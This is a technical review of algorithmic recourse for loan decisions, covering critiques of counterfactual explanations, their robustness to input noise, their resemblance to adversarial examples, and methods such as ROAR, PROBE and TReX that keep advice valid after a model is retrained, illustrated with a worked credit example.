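*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises and then criticises the philosophical case for recourse made in 2020 by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano. They argue that people's long-term plans depend on decisions by banks and employers, and that someone who knows how to reverse a refusal can plan around it. They also stress that a person with recourse could reverse decisions in many situations that might arise, not just a single decision.

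Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't deny that recourse is valuable, but they think helping people understand a decision matters more. In their main example, a bank refuses a 65-year-old mostly because of age. The bank could explain that it would have approved someone five to ten years younger, or that it would have approved this applicant with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. Only the second explanation offers recourse, but it hides the main reason for the refusal and perhaps a ground for a legal complaint.

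It also makes the applicant look responsible for the refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire in a block of flats built with illegally flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed fountains.

This is a good argument against giving recourse alone, but a bank can give both the main reason and a feasible change. Ustun and colleagues propose doing this by adding their list of changes to the notice that American lenders already have to send.

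The disagreement is harder to resolve for people who have no recourse. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from these people and alert developers or regulators, since a list of features would imply that changing those features might help. But if age alone blocks the loan, the 65-year-old needs to know this to contest the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that learning an option is closed also helps people plan. A lender could tell such applicants the reason and state that nothing they could change would lead to approval.

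Barocas and colleagues question other assumptions behind recourse methods. A change in a feature need not correspond to any particular action. "Earn 16 thousand more" could mean a promotion, a second job or a new employer, with different consequences for the application. The same action takes some people more effort than others, and it also affects the rest of a person's life. For example, a second job may get someone the loan but leave nobody at home with the children.

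Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that some obstacles are outside the applicant's control. A teacher who is told that she would have got the loan as an engineer may face discrimination or a shortage of engineering jobs. Paying off $50,000 takes years, but a counterfactual presents it as a single step. Advice can also carry value judgements, for instance if it counts donations to a person's church as "non-essential" spending to be cut.

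### Asking the applicant

One reply to these objections is to give applicants several options, as DiCE and the lists of Ustun and colleagues do. Another is to ask applicants what they find difficult, and in the loan model one question can be enough. Suppose our applicant would rather earn 8 thousand more and stay 1 more year than stay 2 more years. Both options include one more year, so she finds earning 8 thousand more easier than staying a second year. If effort grows in proportion to the change, earning 16 thousand more is easier than either option. The lender should then suggest it, even though all three distance measures compared at the start rank it as the largest of the changes considered.

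Beretta's tool takes this further by letting people adjust the features themselves, and *GAM Coach* (2023) also makes recourse interactive. Preferences and extra options won't remove the teacher's obstacles, but they reduce guessing about individual applicants.

Applicants and lenders may also disagree about which changes are possible. In such cases, Kothari and colleagues recommend an audit that uses only the rules everyone accepts. Adding rules can only remove options, so a person who has no recourse under the shared rules will still have none if more are added.

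Kothari and colleagues, Cheon and colleagues, and Markou and colleagues all tested advice by applying rules to existing records. Their figures measure how often advice is impossible, but not whether applicants find the rest usable. Advice that breaks no rule may still be more than a person can manage.

Applicants may also be able to help themselves by supplying more information. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) considers people who apply with incomplete data, perhaps because documents are expensive or because they value their privacy. Its method, EDFA, chooses which feature to ask for next by how much it would add to the explanation per unit of cost.

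EDFA takes into account that one piece of information can make another relevant. An illness last year may not help predict whether someone repays loans. But if the lender learns that the applicant missed several payments that year, the illness matters because it offers an innocent explanation. A lender using EDFA would therefore ask about the payments first.

Advice based on incomplete data can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the lender doesn't know our applicant's income and assumes the average of 50 thousand. Her score is then −0.3, and the advice is to stay 9 more months. When she reports her real income of 40 thousand, her score after those 9 months is −0.5, and the lender refuses her. Galwaduge and Samarabandu use a separate set of cases to calibrate a guarantee of how likely early advice is to remain valid, and calculate how many cases they need. An applicant could then decide whether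 to act at once or provide more documents first.

On seven financial and medical data sets, EDFA needed substantially fewer features than existing methods and predicted about as accurately. The theory behind it assumes that the lender's model uses the features that are informative about repayment. A lender whose model relies on irrelevant features would get less dependable suggestions about what to ask for next.

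## How much does the explanation change when the input barely changes?

Two loan applicants with almost the same data can receive different advice, and one who almost follows the advice can still be refused. Both problems can arise even when everyone involved is honest.

### Nearly identical applicants

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls a method robust to input changes if similar people who get the same decision also get similar counterfactuals. Even a search that always finds the closest counterfactual can fail this test. The forest of three trees described earlier approves anyone with more than 45 thousand in income and 4 years of employment, or more than 50 thousand and 3.5 years. Two applicants have 3 years of employment each, and one earns 47.4 thousand while the other earns 47.6 thousand. The closest counterfactual for the first is 1 more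 year of employment, at a distance of 0.50. For the second, it is half a year more and an extra 2.4 thousand in income, at a distance of 0.49.

The advice jumps because the decision boundary has a corner, so a better search would not help. But the two recommended changes are almost the same size. If one applicant can reach an approved point with a change of 0.50, and another applicant is 0.02 away from her, the other can reach the same point with a change of at most 0.52. An exact search can therefore give similar people different advice, but the sizes of their changes can't differ by more than the distance between the people, as long as both can make the same changes. Larger gaps arise when the search stops at different local optima. In the earlier example with two valleys, two people 0.2 apart were told to change by 0.9 and 1.9.

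In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) worry that similar people can receive very different explanations. They imagine two financially similar applicants, one of whom needs slightly more income while the other needs much more income and several other changes. To measure instability, they computed a counterfactual for each correctly classified test case, added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature, and computed the counterfactual again. They used a linear model, a decision tree, and a model that assigns each case to the class of the most similar prototype.

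The table shows how far the counterfactuals moved, measured as the median sum of absolute changes. The ranges cover the three models. The noise column gives the average change the noise makes to the case itself, calculated from the number of features.

| Data | Features | Noise | Closest counterfactual | Plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 9.3 to 10.2 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
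| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 23.3 to 24.1 | 21.4 to 23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7 to 57.7 | 48.8 to 49.5 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the cases did, so these tests show little or no amplification. This is consistent with a proof by Artelt and colleagues for linear models. With d features, this noise moves the case by d on average, in squared straight-line distance, and the counterfactual by d − 1. They call the growth with d a "curse of dimensionality", but the noise grows just as fast. They also chose simple models to avoid local optima, so the search is unlikely to have caused the movement. The experiment does not show how often a poor search gives near-identical people very different advice, because it did not test poor searches and the noise was too large for the cases compared to be near-identical.

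Plausible counterfactuals, which have to lie where real cases of the desired class are common, moved less in every test. The reduction was large for the wine data and between 4% and 14% in the other tests. Artelt and colleagues recommend plausible counterfactuals for this reason. But even when slightly different applicants get the same counterfactual, they need different changes to reach it, so the advice still varies.

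Another remedy is to return more than one counterfactual. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) points out that for some decision boundaries, any method that returns only one is unstable. It shows that in some cases a method can guarantee robustness by returning every counterfactual whose distance from the input is within a set tolerance of the minimum. With a tolerance of 0.05, both applicants above would see both options.

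### Can feature weights avoid the jumps?

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that no method that explains decisions with feature weights, as SHAP does, is both robust and useful for recourse on every model. Weights are robust if they change continuously with the input. They are useful for recourse if, whenever a change of limited size would lead to approval, moving the input in the direction of the weights also leads to approval.

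An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who uses between 50% and 66% of their available credit and approves everyone else, and applicants can change their use by at most 10 points. Someone at 51% can only get approved by using less, so the explanation must give credit use a negative weight. Someone at 65% can only get approved by using more, so the weight must be positive. If the weight changes continuously, it is zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets no direction, even though everyone in the band is within 8 points of approval.

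The conflict doesn't arise for every model. In the loan model with the straight boundary, for example, the same direction works for all refused applicants. The theorem is also limited to methods that give each person a single set of weights. A single counterfactual counts as such a set, because the change from x to x′ is a list of numbers, one per feature. A method that returns several options can avoid the conflict, as in the example with two applicants.

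### The resemblance to adversarial examples

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out how closely Wachter's search resembles the attacks that fool image classifiers. They write Wachter's problem as

minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′),

where f is the raw score, s is the target score, and λ now weights the distance instead of the penalty. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner solves

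minimise c × ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′),

where ℓ is a loss that falls to zero once the classifier returns the class the attacker wants. Both trade the size of the change against the output.

For a linear score with weights w and squared straight-line distance, the counterfactual has an exact formula:

x′ − x = (s − f(x)) × w / (λ + ‖w‖²),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. DeepFool, another attack, moves the input by −f(x) × w / ‖w‖². With a target score of zero, the two changes point in the same direction and become identical as λ approaches zero. (The paper gives λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1) as the value at which they match, but this does not follow from its own formula.) In the loan model, measured in units of spread, the weights are 0.5 and 0.8. DeepFool would add 4.5 thousand of income and 1.44 years, which is exactly the straight-line advice from the first table in this report. With λ =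 0.1, Wachter's method would suggest 4.0 thousand and 1.29 years, just short of approval.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then checked whether the methods rank the features' changes in the same order on real data. For neural networks trained on census and bail data, the average rank correlation between Wachter's method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. C-CHVAE, which searches a compressed space, had a correlation of at least 0.98 with an attack that does the same. Correlations between the two families were lower, at 0.63 to 0.74. However, the comparison used straight-line distance and let every feature change, so it left out the sparsity and the limits on permitted changes that distinguish good advice from an attack.

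Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. For them, the two differ in whether the changed features mean something to people, who can understand a change in income but not a change in hundreds of pixels. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that attackers also target tabular data, where the features do have meaning. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does.

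His own distinction is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as the nearest picture of a 9 to a given picture of a 3. He adds, as a less important difference, that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, while an attack works just as well from slightly further away. Closeness matters for an explanation because if it includes an unnecessary change of gender, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

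The argument is convincing as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help a lender much. To know whether the model would misclassify our applicant with 2 more years, the lender would have to know whether she would then repay the loan, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

### Counterfactuals without a real case behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test that does not need the true outcome at x′. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that does not cross the decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same predicted class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated pocket that training happened to produce.

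Suppose the lender's forest also approves anyone who earns between 42 and 43 thousand and has between 2.9 and 3.1 years of employment, although no past customer met both conditions. The closest counterfactual for our applicant is then to earn 2 thousand more. It is valid, but if she earns 4 thousand more, the lender refuses her again.

To find such pockets, the procedure works outwards from the applicant:

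1. It draws many random points around the applicant, no further away than the nearest correctly classified training case from the desired class.
2. It keeps the points with the desired prediction and groups those that a chain of short steps can connect.
3. It marks the group that contains the training case as justified.
4. It extends the search outwards, one training case at a time, to see whether the other groups connect to a real case further away. Groups that stop growing without reaching one are unjustified.

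In one demonstration, a forest of three trees classified 98% of the test cases correctly and still had such a pocket near one of those cases. Laugel and colleagues report that the risk was high on several data sets and that most existing methods do not distinguish justified from unjustified counterfactuals. The test needs the training data and many random points, so it suits a lender whose model uses few features better than an outside critic.

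Being justified is a weaker requirement than being plausible. The path from a justified counterfactual to a real case can be long and pass through regions with no data, so the counterfactual may not resemble any real person. FACE is stricter because its paths move through similar real cases.

### Almost following the advice

An applicant rarely ends up exactly at x′. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that promises a loan if someone saves a certain amount. By the time she has done so, her working hours have fallen slightly and the model still predicts a default. They therefore look for an action that works from every starting point the applicant might plausibly have:

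minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x̃ after action a) = the desired output, for every x̃ in B(x).

B(x) contains everyone within a distance ε of x. It covers errors in the data as well as later changes.

They prove that the lowest-cost ordinary recourse always fails this test. However small ε is, B(x) contains someone for whom the action does not work. The lowest-cost action ends on the decision boundary, so a small disturbance in the wrong direction undoes it. The proof assumes that larger changes have strictly higher costs, that anyone who can make a change can also make a smaller one, and that each feature equals a function of its causes plus a noise term. The second assumption fails for a feature like "has a doctorate", where the only available change may go well past the boundary and leave a margin by accident.

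In a linear model, a disturbance of size ε can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖, so an applicant can protect against it by gaining that many extra points. In the loan model, ‖w‖ is 0.943. If ε is 0.1, which is equivalent to a change of €1,000 in income alone or 0.2 years in employment alone, she needs 0.094 extra points and has to wait 2.24 years instead of 2, or 12% longer. If ε is 0.5, she has to wait 3.18 years, or 59% longer.

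If each year of employment also raises income by 3 thousand, a shortfall in employment lowers income too, and the worst disturbance at ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.121 points. But each extra year of employment adds 0.55 points instead of 0.4, because it also raises income. The robust advice is 1.67 extra years, compared with 1.45 without the margin.

For some models, no margin is large enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that even if everyone has recourse and can change every feature, it is possible that nobody has robust recourse. This happens when the approved region is so thin that every point in it is within ε of a refusal. To make robust recourse easier to find, they suggest training the classifier to behave almost linearly around each case and to rely more on features that people can change.

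Protection against every disturbance in a set can be expensive, and some applicants might prefer a small risk. In 2022, Pawelczyk and other co-authors proposed PROBE, which lets the user choose the probability of failure. The method penalises a candidate when the estimated probability that random errors will undo it exceeds the chosen limit. For a linear score with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ on each feature, this probability is

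P(refusal) = Φ(−score at x′ / (σ‖w‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the boundary the score is zero, so the probability is one half. Here is what our applicant would have to do with σ = 0.1:

| Accepted probability of refusal | Extra years | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | none |
| 25% | 2.16 | 8% |
| 10% | 2.30 | 15% |
| 5% | 2.39 | 19% |
| 1% | 2.55 | 27% |

If she follows the worst-case advice of 2.24 years, she still has a 16% chance of refusal in this setting, because the advice only protects her against disturbances of up to 0.1 and normally distributed errors can be larger.

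In both approaches, the margin makes the applicant wait longer. The lender could instead promise to approve anyone who has followed the advice, whatever else has changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues object that this may hurt both the applicant and the lender if she then defaults. The objection is strong when her situation has become much worse, but weak when she misses the threshold by a hundredth of a point. A lender could accept small shortfalls at little risk and keep the margin for larger uncertainties. Neither calculation accounts for changes to the model, which can make the advice fail even if she follows it exactly.

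### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

Most of the remedies so far leave the model as it is and look for a better counterfactual. Altmeyer warns that insisting on plausible explanations can lead people to trust a model that doesn't deserve it, because a careful search may find the one sensible counterfactual among many absurd ones. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals and adjust the model's weights to minimise

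classification loss + λ₁ [M(x′) − M(x⁺)] + λ₂ × adversarial loss + λ₃ [M(x′)² + M(x⁺)²].

M is the model's raw score for the desired class, x′ is a finished counterfactual and x⁺ is a real case from that class. The λ₁ term penalises the model for scoring the counterfactual higher than the real case. Over time, this lowers the scores in regions without real cases, so the search has to move elsewhere. The adversarial loss trains the model to keep assigning the original class to unfinished counterfactuals from early in the same search, in which no feature has changed by more than a small limit. The last term keeps the scores from growing indefinitely.

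If a feature such as age can't change, the method gives x⁺ the same age as x′ before comparing them, so the comparison doesn't train the model to rely on age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for linear models and under certain assumptions about the data, this makes the model less sensitive to the fixed feature relative to the others.

They compared neural networks trained in this way with conventionally trained ones. The paper's introduction reports that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, but that figure comes from synthetic data arranged in circles. The results on the four real tabular data sets are more modest. In this table, implausibility is the average distance to real cases of the desired class. The other two columns are for searches in which age had to stay fixed.

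| Data | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Validity, conventional and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 1.00 and 0.97 |
| Credit card defaults | −10% | +18% | 1.00 and 0.74 |
| Adult (census) | not significant | not significant | 0.99 and 0.70 |

Implausibility fell by 25% to 63% on these data under a different measure, which compares the whole distribution of counterfactuals with that of real cases. But the averages for cost and implausibility include only valid counterfactuals, so on the credit card and census data they leave out more than a quarter of the people under the new training and almost nobody under the old.

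Altmeyer and colleagues do not consider the lower validity a defect, because a longer search would find more counterfactuals and some of the lost ones were unrealistic. This is reasonable for a lender that has time to search longer, but more plausible suggestions for other applicants don't help an applicant who receives none.

The new training made the networks much more resistant to adversarial attacks. On the synthetic data, accuracy on unaltered cases fell by at most about one percentage point. It changed little on most of the real data, but fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit, one of the two lending data sets. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the conventional network had relied on meaningless associations there, since its accuracy also dropped especially fast under attack. Even if they are right, the lender would make more wrong decisions about ordinary applicants. The protection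 of age also failed on this data set. By their measure, the network's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, but on the credit card data it fell from 0.20 to zero.

Searching for thousands of counterfactuals in every round also makes training slower. In tests on synthetic data, using the method only for the second half of training still produced the desired improvements, so a lender might be able to apply it to a model it has already trained.

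## Does the advice still hold after the model is retrained?

Our applicant needs two more years with her employer, and the lender may retrain its model several times before then. The advice describes the easiest change that would get her approved, so it takes her only to the decision boundary and fails if the boundary moves even slightly against her. If retraining lowers the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.049, she scores −0.04 instead of zero and the lender refuses her again. If small changes to the model are as likely to lower her score as to raise it, the advice has an even chance of failing.

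### What the early experiments found

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one version of a data set and generated counterfactuals for the people it refused. They then trained the same type of model on a newer version and counted how many of the counterfactuals the new model refused. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, the two logistic regressions were 94% and 95% accurate, but the second refused 97% of the counterfactuals from Ustun's integer program and 98% of those from Wachter's algorithm. With XGBoost, the share was less than 1% for both methods. On German credit data, correcting errors in the records and retraining a random forest also invalidated 96% of the counterfactuals from a causal recourse method.

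Rawal and colleagues also calculated how often advice fails when a straight boundary moves a distance m against the applicants. They assume that counterfactuals overshoot the old boundary by varying amounts, which follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ρ. The share that fails is then

1 − e^(−ρm).

If the boundary moves by 0.1 and the average overshoot is also 0.1, 63% of the advice fails. With an average overshoot of 0.5, 18% fails. A search that always stops on the boundary has no overshoot, so all of its advice would fail. Rawal and colleagues conclude that advice requiring less effort is more likely to become invalid, which is a problem for methods designed to find the advice requiring the least effort.

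Advice can also fail when the data stay the same. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, studied models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, a situation known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender could equally well have used

0.06 × income + 0.3 × years employed − 4 ≥ 0.

Anyone whose income in thousands is ten times their years of employment gets the same score from both formulas. If most customers are close to that pattern, the data give little reason to prefer one formula over the other. But after 2 more years of employment, our applicant would score −0.1 under the new formula, so the lender would refuse her. If she instead earned 8 thousand more and worked 1 more year, she would be closer to the pattern and would qualify under both formulas.

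Pawelczyk and colleagues found on two credit data sets that counterfactuals resembling real approved cases usually remained valid under more of the competing models than the closest counterfactuals did, but required larger changes. In one example, a 36-year-old had been 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. An integer program suggested two late payments of 30 to 59 days and two of 60 to 89 days, and left the four longest delays in place. A latent-space method suggested no late payments at all. Most credit models would approve someone with that record, but the person can't undo seven late payments and would have to wait until they dropped out of the records.

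Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, tested even smaller changes. They trained a neural network, generated counterfactuals, and then trained 100 more networks with different random starting weights. On German credit data, 56% to 61% of the counterfactuals from three methods that minimise distance failed to get the desired outcome from the new networks. When Black and colleagues kept the starting weights but removed one training case, the figure was still 28% to 41%.

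They also found that, for neural networks, the size of the recommended change is a poor predictor of how long the advice will last. It explained 6% or less of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed on five of six data sets, and 17% on the sixth. Going further past a straight decision boundary always adds safety, but moving away from one part of a curved boundary can bring the applicant closer to another part.

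Stable Neighbor Search starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the model's output is high and changes slowly. It does this by maximising the average output along a straight line from the point where every input is zero to the candidate. In the loan model, this line would start at an applicant with no income and no employment history. On the German credit data, the method reduced the share of counterfactuals that failed after retraining from new starting weights to between 6% and 12%. However, it also moved the counterfactuals farther from the applicant. For one of the three methods used to generate the ordinary counterfactuals, the distance rose from 1.33 to 3.40.

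### Preparing for the worst model

The lender can instead decide in advance which model changes the advice should survive. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced the first method of this kind, ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse). It looks for the x′ that minimises

[max over g in G of loss(g(x′), 1)] + λ d(x, x′),

where G is the set of models that the lender might use in future. The search alternates between the two parties:

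1. Find the model in G that gives the current x′ the highest loss.
2. Move x′ a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss under that model plus the weighted distance.
3. Repeat until the result stops improving.

Suppose retraining could lower the loan model's income weight by up to 0.01, its employment weight by up to 0.05 and its constant by up to 0.1. Income and employment are never negative, so the worst model for every applicant makes all three changes at once:

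0.04 × income + 0.35 × years employed − 4.1 ≥ 0.

The guarantee more than doubles the change our applicant has to make. She now scores −1.45 instead of −0.8, and each extra year of employment adds 0.35 instead of 0.4. If she changes only her employment, she needs 1.45 / 0.35, or about 4.1, more years instead of 2. If she changes only her income, she needs 36 thousand more instead of 16 thousand.

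This calculation strictly requires approval by every model in G. ROAR only penalises a high loss, so with a badly chosen λ it can recommend less or more than 4.1 years. For neural networks, ROAR also replaces the model with a linear approximation around the applicant.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three pairs of data sets. For each pair, the table shows the share of counterfactuals accepted by a logistic regression trained on the second data set, with the average cost in brackets.

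| Second data set | Wachter's algorithm | Ustun's integer program | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit data after corrections | 0.54 (1.02) | 0.53 (0.85) | 0.94 (3.13) |
| Small-business loans from a later period | 0.31 (3.57) | 0.16 (1.50) | 0.98 (3.14) |
| Students at a different school | 0.29 (8.37) | 0.43 (5.29) | 0.67 (10.88) |

On the corrected credit data, advice from the ordinary methods worked about half the time after retraining, as expected for advice that only just reaches the decision boundary. These methods did worse on the business loans, probably because the boundary moved mostly in one direction. ROAR's advice still worked much more often, but the paper's claim that it achieves this without substantially increasing costs is overstated, since the cost on the German credit data tripled. With a neural network on those data, only 78% of ROAR's advice worked on the original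 model and 72% on the new one.

Failure rates vary widely between studies. For logistic regression and Wachter's algorithm, Rawal and colleagues report that the same correction to the German credit data invalidated 4% of the advice, compared with 46% here. Lakkaraju co-authored both papers. A lender therefore can't rely on a published failure rate and has to test its own models.

The size of G is also hard to choose, partly because it depends on how the lender scales its features. In units of spread, the loan model's weights are 0.5 for income and 0.8 for employment. Suppose each can change by up to 0.1 while the constant stays fixed. Our applicant then needs 3.9 more years of employment if the lender measures both features from zero, but only 2.3 if it measures them from its average customer, who earns 50 thousand and has 5 years of employment. The difference arises because a change in a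 weight affects an applicant's score more the further she is from the zero point, and our applicant is fairly close to the average.

### How much of the extra cost is necessary?

ROAR may also recommend larger changes than robustness requires, because its search can end at a poor solution. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, give an algorithm that finds the best solution for models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. They limit the overall size of the change to the weights instead of the change to each weight separately.

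The simplest version, called L¹, limits the sum of the absolute changes. In the worst model, the whole change is then to the weight of the feature with the largest value. If the changes to our applicant's two weights can add up to at most 0.1, again with features measured from zero, the worst case is a drop of 0.1 in the income weight, which lowers her score by 0.4. She then needs 3 more years, compared with 3.9 when each weight could change by 0.1.

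With d features, there are only 2d candidates for the worst model, because each candidate moves one weight up or down. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the best x′ among the points for which that candidate is the worst model, and it returns the best x′ overall. The search can't get stuck in a local optimum in any of these smaller problems.

Kyaw and colleagues state their theorem for every L^p limit with finite p, but the proof they sketch works only for L¹. Under the L² limit, which caps the straight-line size of the change in the weights, the worst model changes several weights at once. For an applicant with feature values 3 and 4 and a limit of 1, changing one weight lowers the score by at most 4, while changing both, by 0.6 and 0.8, lowers it by 5. Their comparisons with ROAR use L¹, where the proof holds.

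They score each method by adding the loss under the worst model to λ times the distance. For logistic regression on German credit data, ROAR's score was between 21% and 100% above the optimum. On small-business loans, it was between 63% and 2,500% above, although the largest percentage comes from a very low optimum (0.04, against 1.04 for ROAR). Much of the increase in ROAR's score that seems to come from requiring robustness is therefore the result of an imperfect search.

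For neural networks, the algorithm uses a linear approximation, so its result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. It still had the lowest price in every setting, but on the German credit data its advantage over ROAR was less than 9%. No method protected everyone against the worst change to the network. The algorithm also ignores limits on what people can change, so Kyaw and colleagues correct its output afterwards, for example by allowing age to rise by at most two years. They find that on the German credit data, the corrected output cannot reach the highest levels of validity.

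### Which model changes are realistic?

ROAR and the optimal algorithm protect against models that no sensible lender would use. The worst model in the first ROAR example gives the average customer a score of −0.35, so it would reject that customer, whom the current model approves by a wide margin. If customers still repay as they used to, such a model would make far more mistakes than the current one.

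ElliCE, a 2025 method by Turbal and colleagues, considers only models that predict about as well as the current one. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. As Kyaw and colleagues describe it, the method approximates the set with an ellipsoid and guarantees that its advice works for every model inside. For a linear score, the lowest score that any of these models gives to x′ is

score at x′ − √(x′ᵀ E x′),

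where the matrix E describes how far the weights can vary and which of them vary together. In the example of two equally good formulas, the income weight can rise only if the employment weight falls. If the set contains just the models between those two formulas, our applicant needs 2.3 more years instead of 4.1. Her advice is safe if the lender retrains on similar data, but the set offers no protection if customers' behaviour changes and a very different model becomes the accurate one.

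Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, also drop the limit on the weights, because a network's weights can change drastically while its decisions about real cases stay almost the same. Their method, TReX, assumes what they call naturally occurring model change:

- At every point, the new model's output equals the old model's output on average.
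- The output varies little for inputs that resemble real data.
- Neither model's output can change faster than a certain rate between nearby points.

From these assumptions they derive a stability score for a counterfactual x′. It uses k random points xᵢ around x′ and the maximum rate γ at which the model m changes there:

stability(x′) = average of [m(xᵢ) − γ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖].

"Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees" scores a counterfactual x′ by sampling nearby points xᵢ. For each point, it takes the model's output m(xᵢ) and subtracts γ times the distance between xᵢ and x′, where γ is a limit on how quickly the output can change with distance. The score is the average of these values. The paper proves that a counterfactual with a high enough score will, with high probability, remain valid after a naturally occurring change to the model, such as retraining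 on slightly different data. Because γ is often unknown, the practical version of the score subtracts |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)| instead, and the proof doesn't fully cover this version.

In the loan model, stability can be calculated from four points around x′, half a spread away in each direction. If the advice is to stay 2 more years, the average output at these points is 0.50 and the average difference is 0.08, so stability is 0.42. If the advice is to stay 4 more years, stability is 0.62. The user still has to decide what score is high enough.

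The first assumption rules out any general trend in the model's outputs. If a lender becomes stricter in a recession, most people's scores fall, so the new outputs no longer match the old ones on average. The bail data, where retraining invalidated almost all the advice for logistic regression, probably contained such a shift. TReX is better suited to retraining with a new random seed or a few more cases. Hamman and colleagues also prove that a targeted change can invalidate any counterfactual, because someone can always build a nearly identical model that classifies that one point unfavorably.

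*RoCourseNet* (2022) models the shifts in training data that cause a retrained model to change. It searches for the shift that would do the most damage to the advice once the lender had retrained on it. It trains the classifier and the counterfactual generator together, so a lender can't simply add it to a model already in use.

### RecourseBench's test on corrected data

Ahmed and colleagues compared seven methods by generating counterfactuals for a neural network trained on the German credit data and checking them on a network trained on the South German credit data. The second data set is the corrected version of the first, although they call it the future. The test therefore shows what happens when a lender fixes its records, not when its customers change.

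The paper defines future validity as the share of originally successful counterfactuals that remain valid, but the published numbers seem to use all applicants as the denominator. With 50 applicants, ROAR's original validity of 0.90 would be 45 successes and its future validity of 0.68 would be 34, whereas no whole number out of 45 rounds to 0.68. The last column therefore divides future validity by original validity.

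| Method | Original validity | Future validity | Share of valid advice that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| RBR | 1.00 | 0.76 | 76% |
| CVAS | 0.92 | 0.70 | 76% |
| ROAR | 0.90 | 0.68 | 76% |
| TReX | 1.00 | 0.70 | 70% |
| PROBE | 0.60 | 0.34 | 57% |
| APAS | 0.92 | 0.42 | 46% |

ROAR's valid advice still held after retraining as often as RBR's, although ROAR's published figure is worse than those of RBR and TReX. With about 50 applicants, the differences among RBR, CVAS, ROAR and TReX could easily be due to chance. PROBE's low score is less surprising, because it is designed for people who follow the advice inexactly.

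Robust Bayesian recourse (RBR) estimates where the model approves and refuses cases similar to the applicant's, and allows for changes in the data behind that estimate. Its good result here conflicts with the tests by Kyaw and colleagues. For logistic regression on small-business loans, every other method they tested offered a better trade-off between validity and how much the applicant must change.

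LARR is the only method whose advice always held after retraining. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) introduced it as a compromise between preparing for the worst-case future model and trusting a forecast of that model. A good forecast makes it possible to give advice that requires smaller changes, but Kyaw and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LARR, acknowledge that the earlier work gives no concrete way to produce one. LARR also failed completely on the COMPAS network, even without retraining, which qualifies its perfect score.

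Ahmed and colleagues did not include an ordinary method such as Wachter's algorithm in this test, so the results rank the robust methods but don't show how much better any of them is than a method that ignores retraining.

### Should the lender honour its advice?

Rawal and colleagues argue that a lender must be able to approve anyone who fully carries out its advice, and that breaking this promise would harm applicants and damage the lender's credibility. They treat this as a reason to develop more robust methods. A lender could also agree to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

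ROAR places the risk of retraining on the applicant, whereas a promise places it on the lender. Under ROAR, our applicant waits 4.1 years in case the lender adopts the worst model, even if it never does. Under a promise, she waits 2 years, and the lender bears a cost only if its new model would have refused her. The lender decides when to retrain and can spread the losses over many loans, so it is usually better able to bear this risk.

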